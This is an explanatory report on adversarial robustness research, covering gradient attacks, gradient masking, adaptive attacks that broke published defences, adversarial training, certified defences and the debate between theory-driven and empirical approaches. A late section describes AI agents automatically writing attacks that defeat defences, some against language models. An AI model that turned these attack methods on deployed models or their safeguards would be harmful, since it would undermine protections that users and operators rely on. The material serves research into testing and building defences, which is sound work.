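# Theory-driven and empirical methods in adversarial robustness research

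## What do the theory-driven and empirical approaches disagree about?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can usually make an undefended classifier return a wrong label, often with high confidence, by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

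Researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade and have only partly solved it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The most robust model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test pictures, and 75.28% after a standard set of attacks changes each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. The averages for all 98 models are 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier, which was not trained to resist attack, correctly labels 99.5% of the unaltered pictures.

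Researchers take two broad approaches to closing this gap. Some take a theory-driven approach, starting from an account of how people see or reason and building systems that resemble it. Others take an empirical approach, proposing defences, attacking them as hard as they can and keeping the ones that survive. The two groups disagree about where good ideas are likely to come from and, more sharply, about what counts as evidence that an idea has worked.

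### What counts as an adversarial example

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the first publications on attacks against learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the body of the email. A spammer could rewrite the whole message if necessary, so it was surprising when attackers later needed to change very little to fool deep neural networks.

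Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a label they chose. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that was barely visible. In one set of illustrations, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labels altered pictures of different things "ostrich".

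Their other results suggested that the problem was not specific to one network, since many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely different data. Random noise did far less harm. Networks still labeled about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise made the pictures hardly readable, but they labeled none correctly after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong.

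Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. Write a picture x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct label, and let f(x) be the label that the model returns. An attacker succeeds by finding a change δ such that

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where x + δ must still be a legal picture. The expression ‖δ‖∞ (the "L-infinity norm") is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. With the common budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attacker may move every value in the picture at once. Other budgets limit the number of pixels changed (L0) or the overall Euclidean length of the change (L2). All of them stand in for the condition people care about, which is that a person would still give the picture the label y.

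The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as an integral part of any defence, because without one no experiment could refute the claim that a model is robust. Some attackers are satisfied with any wrong label, while someone who writes malware needs a detector to label it "harmless". The threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defence. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, fooling it with larger changes may be informative, but Carlini and colleagues do not count that as a break.

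An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's complete design and parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "grey-box" for partial knowledge and "no-box" for no direct access. Researchers usually test with white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. Kerckhoffs' principle, an old argument from cryptography, also supports this practice by holding that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

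### How gradient attacks work

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are wrong. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows which way to adjust each weight. A white-box attacker can apply the same method to the input image, holding the weights fixed and changing the pixel values in whatever direction raises the loss.

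Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss L for the correct label, and works backwards to get the slope of the loss for each pixel value. The attacker then uses only the sign of each slope, changing each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. On handwritten digits, with a generous budget of 0.25, it made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered pictures.

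Its weakness is that the slopes describe the loss only near the starting picture. After a full-sized step they may point somewhere else. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general-purpose attack. In their version the update is

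xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

with α a step size smaller than ε. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the slopes there, and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Put any value that has left the permitted range back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat from the second step, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

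Suppose a pixel value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. Four steps upwards bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope later changes sign, the value starts to come down, which cannot happen with the single-step method.

The extra steps make the attack considerably stronger. A CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty.

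Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was getting stuck in poor solutions. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, and the loss reached nearly the same value each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for models like theirs, though better-tuned attacks have since lowered the models' accuracy by a few more percentage points.

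### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest example of how changes of 3% per pixel value can have such a large effect. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and returns "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 values. Say that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.1. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount (ignoring the few that are already fully dark or fully bright). Each change adds only about 0.003 to the total. But all of them push the same way, so the total rises by

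3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

The attacker has moved the classifier from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, a score of −4.8 means a 0.8% chance of "dog" and +4.8 means 99.2%.

If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down, the changes mostly cancel. With every weight at size 0.1, the typical shift is about 0.17, some 55 times smaller than the deliberate one. The gap widens for larger images, because the deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of values and the random shift grows only with its square root. At 224 × 224 pixels and the same weights, the deliberate shift would be about 472 and the random one about 1.2. This is why a classifier can pass any amount of testing with random noise and still be easy to fool with deliberate changes.

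Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula for the shift as ε × m × n, for n values whose weights have average size m. They also tested the attack on a real linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. With a budget of ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line between a picture and its adversarial counterpart, and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network. A calculation that is exact for a linear classifier is therefore only a rough guide to a deep network. This weakens the argument that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave in a largely linear way.

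### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried on it. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because trying more attacks can lower the figure but never raise it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test for image classifiers. An image counts as a failure for the model if any of the four attacks succeeds. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, but measured with AutoAttack it was slightly lower, at 44.04%.

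The differences were much larger in other cases. One model in the same comparison had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 79.67% under an improved form of PGD with the usual loss function. All four attacks together reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. The model's output scores were so large that the computed slopes rounded to zero. PGD relies on those slopes, so it missed adversarial examples that existed. Researchers call this gradient masking.

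A proof can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy to complement the upper bound that attacks provide. For one handwritten-digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested, mathematical verification guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure is known to within one percentage point. Most defences have only the upper bound, and its worth depends on how hard someone tried to break the defence.

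### The disagreement itself

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) set out the theory-driven reasoning in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They argue that people can classify pictures but cannot write down how they do it, so they teach networks indirectly, through labelled pictures. The trained network agrees with human judgement on almost all pictures, even noisy ones, but an attacker searches for the exceptions. On this view the remedy is to find out what human vision does that the network does not, and build it in. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that people never classify a single frozen frame, since the eye jitters constantly and its resolution falls off away from the centre. They therefore trained a network on several jittered, noisy copies of each picture at once, at different resolutions.

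In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) goes further, suspecting that existing kinds of network may contain no solution. He wants researchers to look for new kinds, using human vision as a guide. He suggests, among other things, adding feedback connections like those between regions of the visual cortex and relying more on shape than on texture. Because people are both accurate and robust, Borji takes it that the combination is achievable.

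Empirical researchers reply that a defence's resemblance to the human eye is not direct evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works. Human vision has many features, and a designer who copies one of them may have missed whichever one makes it robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defenders to try as hard as they can to break their finished defence, using attacks designed around its particular details.

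The two sides can judge the same new defence by different evidence. A theory-driven researcher will be encouraged if its remaining mistakes resemble those a person might make, while an empirical researcher will want to know who attacked it and for how long.

The two approaches also disagree about the small-budget threat model. Borji considers it contrived and thinks it has kept the field working on the wrong class of models, because a driver needs the car to read a defaced road sign whether or not the defacement is visible. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They therefore consider the test useful, even though passing it proves little about the wider world. Both points seem right to a degree. The dispute is over which problem to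 work on first, which benchmark scores can't settle.

### Three things called theory

The word "theory" causes some confusion here, because researchers use it for at least three kinds of work.

This reference is about models of human perception or reasoning. Here, "theory-driven" describes research that starts from such a model and uses it to build or judge machines.

Explaining why adversarial examples exist is a separate matter. For example, the linear explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues concerns weights, dimensions and slopes, so someone can accept or reject it without having an opinion about human vision.

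For the purposes of this report, a paper can contain many theorems and still belong with the empirical approach. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated budget will alter the output. Mądry and colleagues derive their training method, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against it, from the mathematics of worst-case optimisation. Both count as empirical here because neither needs an account of how people see.

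### Who holds these views

Few researchers would describe themselves by either label. Fort, Lakshminarayanan and Borji have argued for starting from human vision, while Carlini, Athalye, Croce and Hein have focused more on attacks and evaluation. These are differences of emphasis, and many people use both methods. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their biologically inspired network with AutoAttack and added adversarial training to some versions. Carlini and colleagues list measuring the gap between machine and human abilities as one of three common reasons for studying robustness.

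Researchers mostly argue through papers and rebuttals, often over one specific defence, rather than in set-piece debates. Three months after Fort and Lakshminarayanan posted their paper, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) posted a rebuttal, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, which concluded that the network was much less robust than first reported. Fort found a bug in the first version of the rebuttal that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed. In the corrected version, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues thank him and keep their conclusion with revised numbers. They grant that arguments from human vision can help to build intuition for a defence, but call them "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

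## Why do many researchers start from attacks and defences?

Many researchers start from attacks and defences largely because persuasive arguments that a defence works have often turned out to be wrong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Many of them had been presented with sensible explanations of why they should work and experiments in which they worked.

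Many researchers start from attacks and defences partly because the defender publishes first, and the attacker then studies the defence and looks for a way around it. Surviving older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new defence is robust, because nobody designed those attacks to break it. The evidence is much stronger when people who know how the finished defence works try to break it and fail.

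### How a defence can look stronger than it is

Gradient masking, which hid one model's weakness from PGD in Croce and Hein's tests, can come from the design of the defence itself. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which this happens:

- The defence contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. A small nudge to the pixel then usually changes nothing, and occasionally makes the output jump.
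- The defence makes random choices each time it runs, so a slope from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- The defence passes the picture through a long loop of repeated computation, and the slopes shrink to nothing or blow up as the attacker works backwards through it.

Designers often mask gradients by accident, but ordinary experiments can reveal it. An attack with many small steps should beat an attack with one step, and an attacker who can see inside the model should beat one who can't. Allowing larger changes to the picture should raise the attack's success rate. With no limit on the changes, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. And if a gradient attack finds no adversarial example near a picture, trying 100,000 random changes of the same size shouldn't find one either. If any of these expectations fails, the attack is probably malfunctioning.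 Athalye and colleagues warn that these checks may not catch every case.

Thermometer encoding is a good example, partly because it came from a theory. Buckman and colleagues accepted the linear explanation of adversarial examples and tried to break the linearity. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding gave 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack, with perturbations of up to about 8/255.

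Buckman and colleagues' own results included a warning sign. Adversarial pictures made on a different model, without any access to theirs, lowered accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than attackers with access had achieved. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the model by running the real encoding forwards but replacing it with a smooth ramp when computing slopes, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Buckman and colleagues had trained the network on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

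### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, always within the threat model that the defence's own designers had set. (One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers did not intend as a defence.)

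Some defences failed abruptly. Xie and colleagues proposed defending a classifier by resizing each picture by a random amount and adding a random border before classifying it. They thought an attack that accounted for many more of these random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the slopes over a sample of the choices, and their attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 32.8% to 0.0%.

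The other two papers described adversarial training and a close variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either method below what its designers had claimed.

### How to build an adaptive attack

Researchers appeared to learn the lesson. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018, and to nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and broke every one without needing new techniques. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that defeated a different defence in an earlier paper, without working out how to change it for their own.

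Tramèr and colleagues begin by reading a defence's paper and code to find parts that look fragile. They write a loss that measures how close the attack is to success, choose a method for increasing it, look at where the attack fails, and try again. They keep the attack as simple as they can because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed.

Much of the work in designing an attack lies in choosing the loss. One of the thirteen defences has a classifier and a separate detector for each of the ten classes. If the classifier returns "cat", the cat detector checks the picture and may reject it. The designers tested this with an attack that fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong detector was highest. That might be the truck detector, which is not used when the classifier returns "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time, pushed the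 classifier to that label, raised only that label's detector score, and kept the best result over all nine. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

A good loss can also defeat defences that look for suspicious inputs. One detector added noise to a picture and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted more than an ordinary picture's would. It caught many standard attacks because these tend to produce either unusually high confidence or a picture on the border between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues took a genuine picture of another class and altered the input until its scores matched that picture's scores. The detector's designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Score matching reduced it to 17% for the version with one source of noise, and to zero when the attack also averaged over the noise.

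Averaging is the general answer to randomness. If r stands for the defence's random choices, the attacker runs the defence n times and uses the mean slope:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x).

An effective attack can take little computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked a 2018 defence that switched off neurons at random. They averaged ten runs at each step of the attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

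The same idea works on a non-random defence whose loss is too jagged to follow. Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to destroy gradients. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so changing a picture by a fraction of a percent can switch on a different set of neurons and make the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps to find the general trend. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the slopes at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, which took about two million slope calculations per picture. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

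Attackers can also work on a simplified copy of the defence and carry the result over to the original. Many defences clean the picture with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. If g is JPEG compression, it has no useful slope, but its output looks nearly the same as its input. The attacker can therefore run g forwards as usual and treat it as doing nothing when working backwards:

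∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. In one of the thirteen defences, the copy was exact. The designers had included a step that took the exponential of each score and then its logarithm. This step changes nothing mathematically but makes the slopes numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

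The copy has to closely match the original model. Two networks with the same design can differ considerably inside if they started training from different random weights, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks transferred from a copy usually succeed less than half the time. Withstanding these attacks alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack, as designers reported it | Accuracy after a better attack | Who attacked it |
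|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which moves the picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
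| ME-Net, which deletes pixels and fills them in, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | about 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ten adversarially trained detectors acting as the classifier | CIFAR-10 | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The threat models and datasets differ, so the rows do not rank the defences.

### What a broken defence teaches

A successful attack shows that a defence fails, but not necessarily why. Tramèr and colleagues concede that earlier attack papers usually presented only the attack that worked, without explaining how it was found or what else had been tried. They therefore described all thirteen of their investigations from start to finish, including the attempts that failed.

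Attacking a defence sometimes brings researchers closer to explaining why it works. ME-Net deletes and restores pixels before classifying a picture. Researchers attacked its classifier without this step and could not get the accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary classifier would have fallen to about zero. Training on damaged and restored pictures had therefore made the classifier somewhat robust. The researchers left open the question of why such training helps.

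The attack on thermometer encoding left a similar gap. It showed that the apparent gain in robustness came from masked gradients, but it did not test whether near-linearity makes networks vulnerable. A theory can be correct even if a defence based on it fails. Understanding adversarial examples requires more than a list of broken defences, though such a list does remove much false evidence from the discussion.

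Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their breaking all thirteen doesn't show how often defences fail in general. They reported every defence they had initially selected. They were criticising how designers tested their defences, and they say explicitly that some of the underlying techniques may have merit.

Deciding when to stop attacking is also a problem. Tramèr and colleagues expected the ten detectors to survive, and the 37% in the table is the figure they had reached when they stopped. They give three reasons to think the true figure isn't much lower: the defence is simple, it shows no sign of masking, and doubling the attack's steps and restarting it ten times lowered the figure by only about one more percentage point. These reasons are sound, but their judgement could still turn out to be wrong, as the designers' did.

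### What survived: adversarial training

Adversarial training has lasted better than any other defence without a proof. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each picture with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it. For each batch of pictures, it uses PGD to alter the pictures against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. The attack changes as the network does. With seven PGD steps, each update needs roughly eight forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training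 needs one.

The strength of the attack used during training matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues found that training against multi-step attacks gave resistance to such attacks. They did not consider training on examples made against other, similar networks an effective defence, because PGD still reliably fooled the resulting models. The poor results for thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net are consistent with this. When combined with adversarial training, each hampered the attack that supplied the training examples, and the resulting model was less robust than one trained with adversarial training alone.

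Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, consistent with the original claim. They also noted that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet, and that a network trained against one kind of change, such as changes capped in size at each pixel, gains only limited protection against other kinds.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Tsipras and colleagues have argued on theoretical grounds that some loss is unavoidable, while others hold that better training can remove it. Bunzel found that recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones than early robust models did, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

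### What survived: certified defences

A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented, so its guarantee does not depend on how hard anyone has tried to break it. Some methods prove this by calculating how far each neuron's output could move when the input moves by a given amount. These methods work only for certain kinds of network and need a great deal of computation for large ones.

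Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. To classify a picture:

1. Make many copies, adding fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Classify all the copies, and return the label that wins the most votes.
3. From the votes, work out a cautious lower bound p₁ on the winner's true share and a cautious upper bound p₂ on the runner-up's.
4. Compute the radius within which the winner cannot change.

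The radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. The proof rests on overlap. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but most of the new cloud covers the same ground as the old one, so the votes can change only by a limited amount.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the winner has at least 90% of the votes and the runner-up has at most 10%. Then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, measured as the Euclidean length of the change. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value can move by about 3/255. Moving every value by the usual 8/255 would give a length of 1.74, which the certificate does not cover. A larger σ would increase r if the vote shares stayed the same, but the added noise also makes the copies harder to classify and the vote closer.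 The vote shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated high probability.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people read too much into such certificates. A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for all nearby inputs, but not that the label is right. In the paper's example, a useless classifier that returns the same class for every picture, always with 75% of the votes, gets a certificate every time. More seriously, an attacker may have altered the picture before the system receives it, and the altered picture also gets a certificate if its wrong label wins by a clear margin. The paper adds that an attacker who can see the certificates learns which nearby inputs are not worth trying, and that a rotated picture usually falls outside the guarantee.

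How much this matters depends on whether the defender knows the attacker's budget, which is the furthest the attacker can move a picture. Suppose an attacker changes a picture's label by moving the picture a distance d. The certificate for the altered picture can then have a radius no larger than d, because the original picture lies at that distance and has a different label. So if no attacker can move a picture further than 0.5, a certificate with a radius of 0.64 shows that no attacker changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant under these conditions. In practice, though, the defender rarely knows the budget, and the original label may have been wrong anyway.

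The argument applies mainly to deployed systems. In research, the test pictures come with correct labels, so experimenters can count the pictures that a model both labels correctly and certifies. The share of such pictures is still a valid lower bound on robust accuracy.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Building a separate attack for every defence takes weeks of expert work and makes results hard to compare. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a common minimum test. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the model's scores are very large. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients, so masking them does not affect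 it. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, so the designer of a defence cannot weaken the test, even by accident. They found that some of the attacks failed badly on some models, but at least one always worked well.

AutoAttack is the entry test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020 because it was still unclear which methods worked after more than 3,000 papers on robustness. One objection is that designers will produce defences that beat only AutoAttack's four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had evidence for this worry. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that their hand-built attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject inputs.

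RobustBench argues that adaptive attacks are slow and, by definition, impossible to standardise. The benchmark restricts the kinds of model that may enter, flags results that look unreliable, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Each entry shows its AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

The top of the CIFAR-10 table shows why the second column is necessary. The model ranked first in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, is an existing adversarially trained network with an added component called MeanSparse. When evaluators combined AutoAttack's two PGD attacks with BPDA to get around MeanSparse, accuracy fell to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks the model second, behind the same network without MeanSparse, which scores 73.71%. MeanSparse had appeared to add about 1.5 percentage points of robust accuracy, but this gain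 disappeared under the better attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) presented that leading network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The network labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. For comparison with its robust accuracy, Mądry and colleagues' model reached 44%, and a later record by Peng and colleagues was 71%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* cites both of these earlier results as evidence of progress.

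Much of the improvement has come from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes impressive results to larger networks. But Bartoldson and colleagues project that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and ideal synthetic pictures. If they are right, the empirical approach has found a method that works and keeps improving but will not solve the problem without some new idea.

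### Who does the attacking?

The approach depends on researchers being willing to work on both attacks and defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that academia rewards attack research more than defence research. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In security journals and conferences, the counts were 189 and 90. Attack papers also outnumbered defence papers at the main computer-vision conferences, by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR and 17 to 1 at ECCV, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly more defence papers. Zhang's explanation is that an attack paper needs only one success, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work against every attack without much loss of accuracy or speed.

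A different choice of reviews could have changed the totals considerably. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The reviews also cover topics well beyond altered pictures, including stolen models and leaked training data. Zhang acknowledges that the figures show what reviewers chose to cite, not everything researchers wrote.

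Zhang also considers the objection that a field must learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang answers that this may be true of new areas, but researchers have been cataloguing adversarial examples for years, and the gap between attack and defence papers widened as the field grew. A second objection is that the field's real shortage is in the engineering needed to turn existing defences into working products. Zhang partly agrees and wants more support for that work too.

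Carlini, Rando and colleagues complain, from the attackers' side, that academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight or ten defences at once. A published defence can therefore wait years for a proper test. Both complaints could be true, since a field can reward new kinds of attack and still neglect routine checks of individual defences.

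Automation might relieve the shortage. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that, for image defences, a person usually works out the attack and writes code that finds adversarial examples far more effectively than a person could. AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can do the person's part. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and got the code from 46 of those papers running, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidy versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. In the main count, a defence is broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

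The best agent on the real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of 51 defences (21%). It also broke 13 of the 24 course versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the course versions (18 of 24) but fewer of the real defences (13%). Much of the difficulty was practical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 programs into a form it could run attacks on, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. But the agents also lacked the most important skill for this task, because they never found the right fix when masked gradients defeated an attack.

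Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have since done much better on a related task. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code a library of existing attacks on language models, with their past results and a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote new attack algorithms, tested them, and built on the ones that worked, with no person involved. Their algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods, and some developed on unrelated models also worked against a model with a built-in defence. *Claudini* proposes that anyone publishing a defence should have to test it against at least this kind of search.

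Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They reasoned that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. That remains true of a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack, but it applies much less to an agent that can read the defence's code and write a new attack for it.

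## Why do others start from human perception?

Human judgment determines whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, but researchers who measure or certify robustness rarely ask anyone. They assume that a person would give every picture within the perturbation budget its original label. Researchers who start from human perception think this assumption hides much of the problem. They also argue that resisting small changes gives little protection against other kinds of change, that human vision proves a robust solution exists, and that networks fail because they rely on texture where people rely on shape. These four arguments are largely independent, and some have much better support than others.

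### Models that are too robust

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for images on which the assumption fails. Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break the thirteen defences of 2020, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from leading researchers on attacks.

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not people's. Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example, where people change their answer and the model doesn't. Their opening example is a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits. Changing 20 of its 784 pixels turns it into a 5, but a model trained to ignore changes of that size still returns "3".

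Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to a picture x, and O(x) the label that people give it. A change δ within the budget produces an invariance-based adversarial example when f(x + δ) = f(x) but O(x + δ) ≠ O(x).

A single perturbation budget can't rule out both kinds of adversarial example. If the budget is larger than the smallest change that makes people relabel a particular picture, a model that withstands every change within the budget must keep its original label for some image that people have relabeled. If the budget is smaller, some harmless changes lie outside it, and the model may misclassify the results. For example, shifting a digit sideways by a pixel or two alters many pixel values a great deal but leaves the digit just as easy to read.

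Norms don't measure distance the way people perceive it. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch altered in two ways. One version replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds imperceptible random noise. Both changes have the same Euclidean length, so any budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

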